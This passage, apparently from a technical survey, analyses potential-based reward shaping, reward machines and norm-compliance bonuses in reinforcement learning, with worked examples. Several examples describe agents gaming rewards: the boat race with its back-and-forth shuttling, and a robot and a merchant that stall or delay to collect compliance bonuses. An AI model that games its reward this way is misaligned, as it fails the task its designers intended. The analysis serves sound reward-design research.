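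In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) call a reward conservative if it gives the same discounted total to any two endless runs that start from the same state. Suppose F is conservative, and let V(s) be the total from s. A run that begins by taking action a and moving to s′ earns F(s, a, s′) for that step and γV(s′) afterward, so V(s) = F(s, a, s′) + γV(s′). Then F(s, a, s′) = V(s) − γV(s′), which is a potential-based reward with Φ = −V. So if a reward is not potential-based, it is not conservative, and some two runs from the same state earn different totals.

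The two runs' totals from F differ by δ. In the simplest case, the runs separate at the start and never meet again. An adversary can then build an environment in which the agent's only choice is between these two runs, and set the task reward so that the run with the smaller total from F is better for the task by δ/2. That run is optimal before the designer adds F, but the other is better by δ/2 afterwards.

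This argument lets the adversary choose how the environment works. Jenner and colleagues report that the original proof needed every conceivable transition to be possible, including jumps between distant parts of a building. A designer usually knows more. She may know that a robot moves only between neighbouring cells, and be unsure only about the walls. Jenner and colleagues proved that potential-based rewards are still the only safe ones with this kind of partial knowledge, provided that whenever two different next states are possible, different actions could lead to them.

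A designer can justify an extra reward in two ways. She can use a potential, which leaves the optimal policy unchanged even if she is wrong about the environment. Or she can use another kind of reward and check that it does the same in the environment where the agent will work, as with the bicycle at γ = 0.99. That check no longer holds if the environment, the task reward or γ changes.

### Shaping as a gradient

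The word "potential" comes from physics. The energy needed to carry a stone up a hill against gravity depends only on the starting and ending heights, not on the path. Physicists call a force with this property conservative and write it as the gradient, or slope, of a potential. Jenner and colleagues made the analogy with shaping exact. They treat states as points and possible transitions as arrows between them, and define the gradient along an arrow from s to s′ as γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The discounted return replaces the energy added up along the path.

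With discounting, two finite runs with the same start and end earn the same total from a potential only if they also take the same number of steps, because a longer run discounts the final potential more.

In physics, a force with non-zero "curl" cannot come from a potential, and a similar test works for rewards. If a reward is potential-based, any two two-step routes that start in the same state and end in the same state earn the same discounted total. The one-sided bicycle reward fails this test because, from the second position, going forward and then back earns an extra 3, while going back and then forward earns 3γ. The bonus for answering a call only in T2 also fails if the robot gets it just for entering the cell, because going from T1 to B2 through T2 earns the bonus and going through B1 does not.

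A reward that passes the test everywhere is potential-based if any two steps from the same state can continue to a common state. This condition holds on any floor where the robot can always step back to the cell it came from. It can fail at a cell that ends the run, such as the office. Where the condition holds, a designer can check a reward by looking at two-step detours instead of every possible run.

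Jenner and colleagues also show how to split any reward on finitely many states and actions into two parts. The first part is a gradient, which has no effect on the optimal policies. The second part has zero divergence, meaning that at each state, the rewards on outgoing steps balance the discounted rewards on incoming ones, under weights the designer chooses. Once the weights are fixed, the second part is unique, so designers can use it to compare compliance schemes that look different, such as one with a bonus halfway and one with a bonus at the end. If their second parts are the same, the schemes differ only by a gradient and always make the same policies optimal.

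### Other changes that leave the optimum alone

Potentials are the only additive rewards that are safe in every environment, but there are more options when the environment is known. Besides their general condition for a single environment, Skalse and colleagues list particular kinds of change. The main ones are:

| Change to the reward | When the optimal policies stay the same |
|---|---|
| Multiply all rewards by the same positive number | Always |
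| Add a potential-based reward | Always, with Φ zero at terminal states |
| Change the reward for impossible transitions | As long as they remain impossible |
| Move reward between possible outcomes of an action, keeping its expected value | As long as the probabilities of the outcomes remain the same |
| Lower the reward for actions that are already inferior | As long as those actions remain inferior for the task |

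Rewards that cancel out on average can stop canceling when the probabilities of the outcomes change. Suppose the robot's motor is unreliable, so that an attempt to enter the office from B2 succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise carries the robot up to T2. A designer could add 1 for each success and subtract 9 for each failure. The expected addition is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, so no policy's expected return changes. But if the motor is repaired, every attempt succeeds and earns an extra 1, which gives the robot a new reason to prefer that door.

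Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's outcome probabilities differ between the training environment and a new one, a reward equivalent to the original in training can give that action any expected value in the new environment. A designer who finds that a compliance reward produces the right optimal policy in simulation has therefore learned little about whether it will do so in a building where the motors behave differently. The proof relies on rewards that depend on an action's outcome as well as the action itself.

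The list also distinguishes agents that always choose the best action from agents that sometimes err. One standard model of an erring agent, the Boltzmann-rational policy, chooses each action with a probability that falls exponentially with how much worse the action is than the best one. Adding a potential leaves these probabilities unchanged, but lowering the reward for inferior actions makes mistakes rarer. A penalty for a violation that was already bad for the task is therefore redundant if the agent never errs, but useful during training, when every agent is imperfect.

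### What a potential does for learning

If a potential has no effect on the optimal policy, its only use is to help the agent find that policy sooner. Wiewiora showed that, given the same experiences, a Q-learning agent that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for every action in s. If both agents choose actions by comparing estimates, they also behave the same way. The designer is in effect giving the agent a first guess about how good each state is.

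The ideal potential for each state is its true value under an optimal policy. Every optimal action then has an expected shaped reward of zero, and every other action has a negative one, so the agent doesn't need to look ahead. Designers do not know these values in advance, but they can estimate them. In one experiment that Klassen describes from the 1999 paper, an agent crossed a grid where each move earned a reward of -1 and went in the intended direction 80% of the time and in a random direction otherwise. The potential was minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, since the agent could expect to get about 0.8 cells closer with each move. In another experiment, the agent had to collect numbered flags in order, and the potential rose with each flag.

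Even the ideal potential does not guarantee fast learning. Müller and Kudenko tried it on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. The agent learned quickly when its initial estimates were zero, but it had not converged after 100,000 training steps when they were all 1 or all −1. If the estimates start too high, the agent has to try every action to find out that most of them are worse. If they start too low, it may settle on the first action it tries.

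They also show that the shaping reward for a single step can have the wrong sign. When the potential is positive, a step that improves it by less than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ earns a negative shaping reward. At γ = 0.9 and Φ(s) = 9, that includes any improvement smaller than 1. An agent early in training may learn to avoid such a step, even though shaping doesn't change how policies rank by total return.

The classical guarantee, as restated in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026), also assumes that the potential stays fixed. Many current systems, however, adjust the extra reward during training. Müller and Kudenko note that earlier work extended the guarantee to potentials that change over time, but that the extra reward is then no longer equivalent to changing the initial estimates.

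### A progress reward in NormGym

Designers still use progress rewards that are not potential-based. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent example, a test environment in which a newcomer joins a simulated community, such as the customers of a café. The newcomer has to reach two goals in order, typically a seat or counter and then an exit. The community follows one of 50 hidden rules, for instance that everybody must leave by the left door or may move only on even-numbered turns. The newcomer can learn the rule only by watching the others and seeing who receives a public mark for breaking it.

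The study is mainly about language models, the best of which, Claude Opus 5, reached both goals without a violation in 55.3% of test episodes on the layout where it had learned the rule. For comparison, Li and colleagues used Q-learning with neural networks to train agents separately for each rule, over a million steps in the café. These agents earned 10 for each goal and lost 0.1 per step, 5 per collision and 20 per violation, with γ = 0.99. A variant added 6 for each move that shortened the distance to the current goal and subtracted 6 for each move that lengthened it. Li and colleagues state that this added reward is not discounted potential-based shaping and "need not preserve the sparse-reward optimum".

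The table gives results in percent, each from 150 test episodes. An episode that achieves only one of the two goals counts as half a task success. Joint success requires both goals and no violation. The networks are either plain (MLP) or designed for maps and images (CNN).

| Layout and network | Task success, without → with progress reward | Joint success, without → with progress reward |
|---|---|---|
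| Café, MLP | 10.7 → 39.0 | 8.0 → 8.7 |
| Café, CNN | 16.0 → 54.7 | 12.7 → 7.3 |
| New layouts, MLP | 3.0 → 19.0 | 2.0 → 1.3 |
| New layouts, CNN | 11.3 → 17.0 | 2.0 → 2.0 |

The progress reward made the agents much better at reaching their goals, but no better at doing so within the rules.

While the goal stays the same, this reward is close to one based on a true potential. Moving one cell towards the goal and back earns 6 − 0.99 × 6 = 0.06, but the two steps incur about 0.2 in penalties, so the agent cannot gain by circling as the bicycle did. The reward equals that from a true potential of −6 per cell of distance, minus 0.06 per step for each cell still to go. This difference favours reaching the goal quickly and could discourage following a rule that requires waiting or a detour, but the effect is small compared with a penalty of 20.

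The change of goal from chair to exit matters more. When the agent reaches a chair, the distance to its goal jumps from zero to the distance between the chair and the exit. A potential would subtract 6 for each cell of that jump, but a reward capped at 6 in magnitude cannot. The agent then earns 6 for each cell on the way out. If any chair counts as the goal, one that is five cells farther from the exit earns the agent about 30 more before discounting. That exceeds the penalty for a single violation, so a forbidden chair could become the better choice.

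The success rates do not show whether that happened, because the agents were far from any optimal policy. Without the penalties or the progress reward, task success in the café was 100% for one network and 98.3% for the other. The penalties reduced this to 10.7% and 16.0%. The agents waited on about 55% of their steps and did nothing but wait in about a fifth of the episodes. The second network's joint success fell from 12.7% to 7.3%, but that is a difference of 8 episodes in 150, with only one training run per rule.

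A designer could ensure that shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal by adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward at each step, where Φ is −6 times the length of the shortest remaining route through both goals. Φ would then depend on both the agent's position and which goal it has already reached.

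## Where the invariance guarantee stops: episode ends, actions and history

Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is optimal because it adds a state's potential to the agent's return when the agent arrives and subtracts it when the agent leaves. The two don't cancel if the episode ends before the agent leaves, if the potential depends on the agent's next action, or if someone changes the potential between arrival and departure. The remainder then acts as an ordinary bonus or penalty, which can change the optimal policy.

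### Episodes that end

When the discounted shaping rewards are summed, all the potentials cancel except the first and last, so an episode that ends in state s_T after T steps adds γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) to the return. The agent can influence the first term through both where it stops and how long it takes to get there.

Suppose a robot earns 7 for leaving a building by a near exit, one step away, and 10 for leaving by a far exit, three steps away. At γ = 0.9, the far exit is better because its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1, compared with 7 for the near exit. The designer now adds shaping, with a potential of 0 at the start and the same potential at both exits. The table shows the total return for three values of the exit potential.

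| Run | Exits at 0 | Exits at 10 | Exits at −20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near exit | 7 | **16** | −11 |
| Far exit | **8.1** | 15.39 | −6.48 |
| Never leave | 0 | 0 | **0** |

A positive potential at the exits favours finishing early, and a negative one favours finishing late. With a potential of −20, the robot does best by staying inside forever, because the leftover term then shrinks to zero. Giving all the exits the same potential guarantees that the optimal policy stays the same if every episode has the same length, or if γ is 1 and every episode ends. When γ is below 1 and lengths vary, the guarantee holds only if that shared potential is zero.

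Müller and Kudenko point out that the condition also applies when a step limit cuts a training episode short. The robot could be in any cell when this happens, so a cell whose potential is normally −2 has to count as zero for that one step. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, credit the general remedy to Marek Grześ (2017). The designer uses the ordinary potential at every step except the last, where the potential is zero regardless of the state or the episode's length.

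The same remedy makes a constant reward of 1 per step safe in tasks that end. At γ = 0.9, this reward corresponds to a potential of −10 in every state. If the final potential is set to zero, the reward for the last step is 10 instead of 1. That equals the discounted total the agent would have collected by continuing forever, so it gains nothing by stalling. Müller and Kudenko note that an earlier analysis of constant reward shifts left out the condition on terminal states.

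### Potentials that depend on the action

Norms usually concern actions, so a designer may want to give a potential to an action in a state, such as helping in T2. In 2003, Eric Wiewiora and two colleagues extended shaping to such cases with the reward

F = γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a),

where a′ is the agent's next action. A standard reward function cannot express this, because it pays for a step before the agent has chosen what to do next. The larger difficulty is that the total from taking action a in state s is now −Φ(s, a), which differs between actions.

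On a run without a call, the robot in B2 earns 10 by moving right into the office, while the detour through T2 and T3 has a return of 8.1. The designer recommends moving right by giving that action a potential of 3 and everything else a potential of zero. Shaping reduces the return from moving right to 10 − 3 = 7, so the robot takes the detour even though the designer recommended the best action.

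The agent has to add Φ(s, a) back when it compares actions. Moving right then scores 7 + 3 = 10 and the detour still scores 8.1. The advice is still useful early in training, when the estimates are all zero and the added potential alone decides which action the agent tries first. According to Bahrpeyma, sound advice about actions has to change how the agent selects actions rather than its reward.

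### Potentials that change during training

Designers may want to revise a potential as they learn more about the task. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko showed in 2012 that this is safe if the shaping reward is

F = γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s),

where Φₜ is the potential in force when the agent leaves s, and Φₜ₊₁ the one in force when it arrives in s′. In Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem, a task that never ends also needs potentials that stay within fixed bounds. An episodic task needs a terminal potential that doesn't depend on the last action, usually zero. The total is then −Φ₀(s₀) for every policy.

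The pairing is easy to get wrong. If the robot receives a potential of 5 on arrival in T2, and the designer lowers the potential to 2 before subtracting it on departure, the robot keeps the difference of 3. It then has a reason to be in T2 whenever the designer is about to lower the potential.

Many agents also store past steps and learn from them again later. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways to update the shaping reward of a stored step. Recalculating only the arrival term with a newer potential breaks the cancellation. Recalculating both terms with the current potential is valid shaping at that moment, but each revision gives the agent a new learning problem. If the potential depends on the agent's own estimates, the theorem covers only a process whose state includes those estimates, so it does not guarantee invariance in the original environment.

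### Turning any bonus into a potential

Most designers think in terms of bonuses, such as "1 for each step towards the injured person", and not in terms of potentials. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, examine a method that Anna Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2015 to convert one into the other. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second set of estimates, Φ(s, a), from the bonus b with its sign reversed. Once these estimates settle, they satisfy on average

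Φ(s, a) = −b + γΦ(s′, a′),

and so γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = b. The shaping reward ends up equal to the bonus, yet it has the form of a difference in potentials.

Because Φ depends on the action and changes over time, the agent has to add a correction when it chooses an action. Harutyunyan and colleagues argued that this correction should be the initial potential Φ₀, so if the designer sets Φ₀ = 0, the agent can ignore it. That result is suspect, because an agent that receives the bonus b at every step and makes no correction is just maximising task reward plus bonus.

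Behboudian, Harutyunyan and colleagues found the error. The cancellation for an action at time t begins with −Φₜ(s, a), so the correction has to be the current potential, and Φ₀ is right only for the first action.

The test used a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and γ = 0.3. A deliberately bad adviser gave a bonus of 1 for moving away from the goal. From a cell next to the goal, the agent could enter it immediately for a return of 1. It could also step back for the bonus, come back, and enter the goal two steps later, for a return of 1 + 0.3² = 1.09. As expected from these returns, the 2015 method did not converge to the optimal policy, and more exploration did not help. With the current potential added back, the agent found the optimal policy.

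With the corrected method, the agent learned more slowly than one without advice when the adviser rewarded moves towards the goal. A positive bonus makes Φ increasingly negative during training. The potential that the agent adds back is then lower than the potential used in earlier shaping rewards, so the correction discourages the actions that the adviser recommends.

Behboudian and colleagues therefore proposed policy invariant explicit shaping (PIES), which leaves the reward unchanged. The agent learns its task estimates Q from the task reward only and learns Φ separately. It chooses the action with the highest value of Q − ξΦ. The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero, after which the advice has no influence. With PIES, the agent found the optimal policy despite the bad adviser and learned faster with the good one. But the best value of C on the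 small grid was 5 for bad advice and 50 for good advice, so a designer needs some idea of how good the advice is before choosing C.

### Bonuses that the agent pays back

Another group of conversions comes from research on intrinsic motivation, or extra rewards for exploring. These rewards can also fail. Forbes and colleagues cite an experiment in which an agent rewarded for unpredictable sights became "addicted" to a screen of flashing random images.

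Their method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), gives the agent its bonuses as usual until the last step of the episode, and then takes them all back. If Fₙ is the bonus at step n, counted from 0, and the episode has N steps, the last step pays

−(γ^(1−N)F₀ + γ^(2−N)F₁ + … + γ^(−1)F_(N−2)).

The powers of γ offset discounting, so the bonuses and the later deduction cancel exactly. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the designer gives the robot a bonus of r for helping on its third step. When the robot delivers on its fifth step, it loses r/0.81, or about 1.23r. Discounted to the start, both amounts are 0.81r.

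Forbes and colleagues prove that PBIM preserves the optimal policies if the bonus at each step doesn't depend on later actions. A bonus for fulfilling a norm meets this condition. The method also requires every episode to end. Without a step limit, a robot that gets a bonus at every compliant step could stall forever and never reach the final step, where PBIM takes the bonuses back.

Early in training, a large negative reward at the end of an episode can teach the agent that late states are bad. A normalised version of PBIM therefore subtracts the average from each bonus. Forbes and colleagues tested it in a simulated building where the agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, with a bonus of α for its first visit to a state, α/2 for the second and so on. The table shows the number of training steps until convergence, in millions, and then the average episode length after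 convergence.

| Setting | No bonus | Plain bonus | Normalised PBIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.005, γ = 0.99 | 2.95; 35.9 | 1.46; 37.3 | 1.67; 36.4 |
| α = 0.02, γ = 0.995 | did not converge | 2.88; 60.5 | 1.67; 51.8 |
| α = 0.025, γ = 0.995 | did not converge | 6.07; 62.0 | 1.26; 51.2 |

With the larger bonuses, agents under the plain scheme took longer routes, and taking back the bonuses removed much of this detour. The version without normalisation converged only in the first setting.

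*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) generalizes the timing of this subtraction. In generalized reward matching (GRM), the designer chooses what share of each bonus to subtract at each step from then on. Each bonus must be subtracted in full, exactly once, by the end of the episode and never before the agent receives it. Subtracting a bonus immediately cancels it, and subtracting it on the last step gives PBIM. The paper proves that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies. In practice, the designer can subtract each bonus after a fixed number of steps, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. A fixed delay would also prevent a robot from keeping its bonuses by stalling forever.

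### Corrections that depend on the action

All these schemes make the total bonus the same for every action. The guarantee doesn't require this, since a bonus can favour some actions as long as the best action for the task stays best. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) use this freedom in their ADOPS method, described in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*.

The agent keeps separate estimates for the task and for the bonuses. Let V be the task return of the current policy from state s, and Q its task return if the agent first takes action a. Let W(s) be the policy's future bonuses from s. The action ties with the current policy if its immediate bonus is

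V − Q + W(s) − γW(s′).

If the action is worse for the task than the current policy, ADOPS caps its bonus just below this amount. If the action is at least as good, ADOPS raises its bonus to this amount if it is lower.

Suppose the robot is in T2 with the call unanswered, and the designer offers a bonus of 5 for helping. Without the bonus, going straight to the office returns 9 and helping first returns 8.1. If there are no other bonuses, a bonus of 0.9 would make the two returns equal. ADOPS therefore cuts the bonus from 5 to slightly less than 0.9, and the robot leaves without helping.

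ADOPS allows episodes that never end and bonuses that depend on later actions, but it needs accurate estimates and a learning algorithm that settles only on "stable" policies. A policy is unstable if changing its action in one state gives a policy that the agent would prefer under any mixture of the two policies.

Forbes and colleagues compared the methods on Montezuma's Revenge, a video game with long episodes and very rare rewards. The bonus came from random network distillation, which rewards the agent for reaching states where a prediction network makes large errors. PBIM never scored a point because of discounting, although they ran each version only once. At γ = 0.99, PBIM must subtract about 23,000 on the last step of a 1,000-step episode to offset a bonus of 1 on the first. GRM did best with a one-step delay but still scored significantly less than the plain bonus. PIES did well at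 first, then declined as its bonus weight approached zero halfway through training, and never recovered.

All versions of ADOPS had higher average scores than the plain bonus, but only one was significantly better (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each). That version phased in the corrections gradually, so the agent received unmodified bonuses early in training and the invariance guarantee did not apply then.

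Because all these conversions preserve the task's optimum, none of them can make the robot answer the call. The designer must first add a large enough compliance term to the reward. Shaping can then help the robot learn the optimal policy for this combined reward.

### Rewarding progress through a rule

A potential that guides an agent through a rule has to reflect what has already happened. In *Subgoal-based Reward Shaping to Improve Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, Okudo and Yamada (2021) let the potential depend on the whole list of states the agent has visited. The potentials still cancel, because the list is the same when the agent leaves a state as when it arrived. Their potential is a constant times the number of subgoals reached so far. Their proof assumes runs that never end, so in an episodic task the designer has to set the potential to zero at the end of each episode, however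 many subgoals the agent has reached.

For a temporal norm, the automaton's state already summarises the relevant history. The designer can define a potential Φ(s, q) on product states, where s is the environment's state and q the automaton's, and pay

γΦ(s′, q′) − Φ(s, q).

The enlarged process is an ordinary MDP, so the basic theorem applies to it directly. Bahrpeyma treats this as a fixed potential on a larger state space, even though the shaping reward for the same move can change during a run.

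Suppose the robot pays a penalty of 3 for reaching the office while it still owes help, which is enough to put helping first ahead of the straight route on a run with a call, by 6.561 to 6.3. Let the potential be minus the number of steps needed to help, if necessary, and then deliver. It is −5 at the start, −4 in (B2, Owing), −3 in (T2, Owing), −2 in (T2, Idle), −1 in (T3, Idle) and 0 at the office. The extra rewards are:

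| Route | Extra reward at each step | Discounted total |
|---|---|---|
| Help first, then deliver | 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1 | 5 |
| Straight to the office | 1.4, 4 | 5 |

Helping remains better by 0.261. The violating step earns an extra 4 immediately, but it also ends the run, so the robot gets no further shaping reward.

A designer might want to remove this reward by giving the office a potential of −10 after a violation. The violating step would then earn 0.9 × (−10) + 4 = −5 instead of 4, the same effect as raising the penalty from 3 to 12. This may be sensible, but it changes the compliance reward, so the theorem no longer covers it.

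### Potentials computed from the reward machine

Toro Icarte and colleagues automated the choice of potential for reward machines whose rewards are fixed numbers. They treat the machine as a small decision process of its own, in which the agent can make any event happen. Value iteration then finds the best return from each machine state. It starts every state's value at zero, then repeatedly replaces each value with the highest available sum of the immediate reward and γ times the next state's value, until the values stop changing.

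In their task, the agent earns 1 for bringing coffee to the office without breaking a decoration. At γ = 0.9, the value is 1 once the agent has the coffee, 0.9 before that, and 0 after the task ends. Their potentials are the negatives of these values. The table compares the shaping rewards with and without the minus sign, excluding the task's reward of 1.

| Step | Potential = value | Potential = −value |
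|---|---|---|
| Nothing happens, no coffee yet | −0.09 | 0.09 |
| Reaching the coffee | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing happens, coffee in hand | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Delivering the coffee | −1 | 1 |
| Breaking a decoration, before / after the coffee | −0.9 / −1 | 0.9 / 1 |

Without the minus sign, each uneventful step is penalized more after the agent has fetched the coffee than before, so an inexperienced agent may learn that carrying coffee is bad. With the minus sign, the same steps earn more after the coffee is fetched, which encourages the agent to move on to later stages of the task. However, the minus sign also gives the agent an immediate reward for breaking a decoration. Toro Icarte and colleagues acknowledge this problem and explain that they cannot give good and bad endings different potentials without losing the guarantee. The optimal policy is the same in both columns.

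In experiments on two grid worlds, this shaping improved Q-learning on product states. It did not help a hierarchical method that learned a separate policy for each transition of the machine, nor did it help in tasks with continuous states. One limitation is that the method uses no information about the environment. The potential changes only when the machine changes state, so it doesn't indicate to the robot where the coffee is.

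A real robot may also be unsure which events have occurred. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use detectors that report probabilities. In their example, the agent steps onto the coffee machine's cell and the detector reports coffee with a probability of 0.65. The agent's belief is then about 0.65 that the reward machine has moved to its next state and 0.35 that it hasn't. The potential of this belief is the average of the machine states' potentials, weighted by their probabilities.

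Parac and colleagues set the potential of a machine state to the total number of states minus the number of transitions still needed to reach success. Their machine for the coffee task has four states, so success has a potential of 4. The states before and after fetching the coffee both have a potential of 3, because the machine allows the agent to get coffee and reach the office at the same time, which puts success one transition away from either state. This potential therefore doesn't encourage the agent to fetch the coffee, even though the building may have no place where both events happen at once.

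The potential of 4 for success also brings back the problem of episode ends. Unless the designer resets the potential of the whole belief to zero on the last step, up to 4γᵀ is left over. Speed is already an advantage in a task that only rewards finishing, but this leftover can make a quicker route preferable despite its greater risk of failure.

### The boat race

The boat race, a test environment that Jan Leike and colleagues published in 2017, illustrates the kind of fault that shaping cannot repair. The agent is meant to sail clockwise round a track, and it earns a reward each time it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. But it can also collect the reward repeatedly by moving back and forth over a single arrow tile.

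Suppose the track is a ring of eight cells with an arrow on every second one. Entering an arrow cell clockwise earns 3, every step subtracts 1, and the race never ends. Starting just before an arrow, an agent earns alternating rewards of 2 and −1 whether it keeps circling clockwise or moves back and forth between that cell and the arrow. Both policies are optimal at every discount factor, so the reward gives the agent no reason to prefer racing.

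A potential based on the agent's position adds the same total to sailing round and to shuttling, so the two remain tied. A reward machine can break the tie with four states, one for each arrow that could be next, and a reward of 3 only when the agent enters the expected arrow clockwise. Sailing round earns the same as before, but shuttling earns 3 only once and then loses 1 per step.

The designer can now add shaping with a potential equal to minus the number of clockwise steps to the next arrow. The next arrow is the next one on the track under the original reward, and the one that the machine's current state requires under the reward machine. The table gives the returns at γ = 0.9.

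| Reward | Sailing round | Shuttling |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.79 | 5.79 |
| Original with shaping | 6.79 | 6.79 |
| Reward machine | 5.79 | −7 |
| Reward machine with shaping | 6.79 | −6 |

The automaton changes which behaviour is optimal, and shaping raises both returns by 1 in either case. The best move in each cell is always to the next cell clockwise, so an agent could sail round without knowing the automaton's state. But the reward depends on that state, which distinguishes a new arrow from one the agent has just crossed.

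## Pay for every compliant step: vacuous compliance and stalling

In the boat race, an automaton took away the agent's reason to move back and forth over one arrow. An automaton can also create such a reason if the designer gives a bonus for every step that complies with a conditional norm, because the agent then gets the bonus even when the norm requires nothing of it.

### A bonus when no rule applies

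The automaton for "always (β implies α)" leaves its accepting state, Kept, only at a step where β is true and α is false, so it stays there as long as β is false. Neufeld and colleagues state this as a proposition that also covers maintenance and achievement norms, whose formulas impose a requirement only after the trigger.

A restraining bolt that gives a reward of r for satisfying such a formula therefore gives r at every step to an agent that never meets the trigger. Robohub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025), an article by two of the researchers, gives the example of a rule that cars must stop when pedestrians are at a crossing. A car would receive the bonus whenever there were no pedestrians, and might learn to prolong its trip instead of reaching its destination.

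If the bonus is too large, the robot on six cells stalls when nobody calls, as it did on a run with a call. Without a call, driving straight to the office returns 9 + 1.9r at γ = 0.9, while moving between B1 and B2 forever still returns 10r, which is more once r exceeds about 1.11.

### The travelling merchant

A narrow range of bonuses worked for the robot, but Neufeld and colleagues give an example in which no bonus works. A merchant crosses a map to a market, extracting ore from rocks and wood from trees on the way. It earns 50 for each resource it extracts and 100 for each one it unloads at the market. The rule forbids extracting wood, and the merchant earns a bonus of r at every compliant step.

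The merchant starts in a dangerous area, under attack from bandits. It can fight its way out, or it can try to escape, which always fails. After 15 failed attempts, it loses 50 points and the run is over. Neufeld and colleagues compare three policies:

- The compliant merchant fights, extracts the ore, leaves the tree alone and sells the ore.
- The violating merchant fights, extracts both ore and wood, and sells both.
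- The stalling merchant keeps trying to escape until the run ends.

The first two policies extract the ore at step 2 and reach the market at step 10, counting from 0. The violating merchant takes the wood at step 4. The table lists each policy's task return and total bonus separately, with numerical values for γ = 0.9.

| Policy | Task return | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ = 75.37 | r for 10 steps = 6.513r |
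| Violating | 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ = 143.04 | r for 10 steps, minus rγ⁴ = 5.857r |
| Stalling | −50γ¹⁵ = −10.29 | r for 15 steps = 7.941r |

The compliant merchant earns at most one of its ten bonuses for leaving a tree alone. Its other bonuses, and all 15 of the stalling merchant's, come from steps where the rule does not apply.

The bonus has to meet two demands. To make compliance better than violation, the 0.656r that the violating merchant loses must be more than the 67.67 it gains on the task. In general this means

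r > 50 + 100γ⁶,

which is 103.14 at γ = 0.9. To make compliance better than stalling, the extra 1.428r from stalling must be less than the 85.66 that stalling costs on the task. In general this means

r < (50 + 100γ⁸ + 50γ¹³) / [γ⁸(1 + γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴)],

which is 59.99 at γ = 0.9. No number is both above 103.14 and below 59.99.

The total returns for three bonuses show what the merchant does instead.

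| Policy | r = 50 | r = 80 | r = 110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 401.0 | 596.4 | 791.8 |
| Violating | **435.9** | 611.6 | 787.3 |
| Stalling | 386.8 | **625.0** | **863.2** |

Violating is the best of the three policies up to a bonus of about 73.6, and stalling is best above that. At r = 110, the bonus finally makes taking the wood worse than leaving it, but the merchant does better still by never reaching the tree.

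### What happens after a violation

In this calculation, the violating merchant loses the bonus for one step and earns it again from the next step on, so the automaton must return to Kept after a violation. But the standard automaton for "always (β implies α)" stays in Broken forever after a violation. Neufeld and colleagues don't introduce resetting automata until later in the paper, as part of their own remedy.

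If the automaton never recovers, the violating merchant collects the bonus only for its first four steps, a total of 3.439r. Compliance then beats violation once r exceeds 22.0, so any bonus between 22.0 and 59.99 makes the compliant policy the best of the three. The conclusion that no bonus works depends on assuming that the automaton recovers, which the formula does not support.

But the merchant has other options. It can try to escape a few times, then fight and carry on to the market. Its state has to record how often it has failed, since the penalty depends on that, so it can follow such a policy. If V is the total return of the compliant policy, putting it off by k failed attempts gives

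(1 − γᵏ) × r/(1 − γ) + γᵏV.

This is a weighted average of V and r/(1 − γ), the value of receiving the bonus forever. Delaying therefore increases the return whenever r/(1 − γ) is greater than V, and each additional failed attempt increases it further. At γ = 0.9, the condition is 10r > 75.37 + 6.513r, or r > 21.6.

Preventing the violation takes a bonus above 22.0, so no bonus works at γ = 0.9 even if the automaton never recovers, though the margin is small. At r = 50, for example, the merchant's best plan is to fail 14 times, then fight, leave the tree alone and sell the ore. This plan obeys the rule and completes the task, and it returns about 477, compared with 401 without the 14 wasted steps.

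### Other discount factors

Whether any bonus works also depends on γ. To prevent the violation, the bonus must be above the relevant figure in the table's second or third column. It must also be below the figure in the fourth column to stop the merchant from giving up altogether, and below the figure in the fifth to stop the merchant from putting off the journey.

| γ | Violation, automaton recovers: r above | Violation, automaton never recovers: r above | Giving up: r below | Putting off: r below |
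|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 76.2 | 20.7 | 123.3 | 79.6 |
| 0.85 | 87.7 | 21.1 | 82.4 | 42.5 |
| 0.90 | 103.1 | 22.0 | 60.0 | 21.6 |
| 0.95 | 123.5 | 23.3 | 47.3 | 8.8 |
| 0.99 | 144.1 | 24.6 | 41.2 | 1.5 |

With only the original three policies and an automaton that recovers, a workable range exists when γ is below about 0.844. At γ = 0.8, it runs from 76.2 to 123.3. If the merchant can also delay and then deliver, γ has to be below about 0.803, and the range at γ = 0.8 shrinks to 76.2–79.6. If the automaton never recovers, the limit on γ is just under 0.9.

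A lower γ helps because the merchant earns 50 for the ore early on, while the extra bonuses from a longer run come at the end. A designer who learned that the merchant was stalling could therefore try lowering γ. Neufeld and colleagues object that γ may already have been tuned to help the agent learn its main task, in which case the designer may not be free to change it.

The reply is reasonable, because γ also affects how the agent does its task. At γ = 0.9, 100 points at the market ten steps away are worth 34.9 now, and at γ = 0.8 they are worth 10.7. If someone offered the merchant 11 points for its ore on the spot, it would refuse at 0.9 and accept at 0.8. Lowering γ to stop the stalling could therefore make the merchant sell its ore too early. Many designers choose values close to 1 so that the agent takes distant rewards into account, and in this example those values allow only the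 smallest bonuses.

### A wage and a fine

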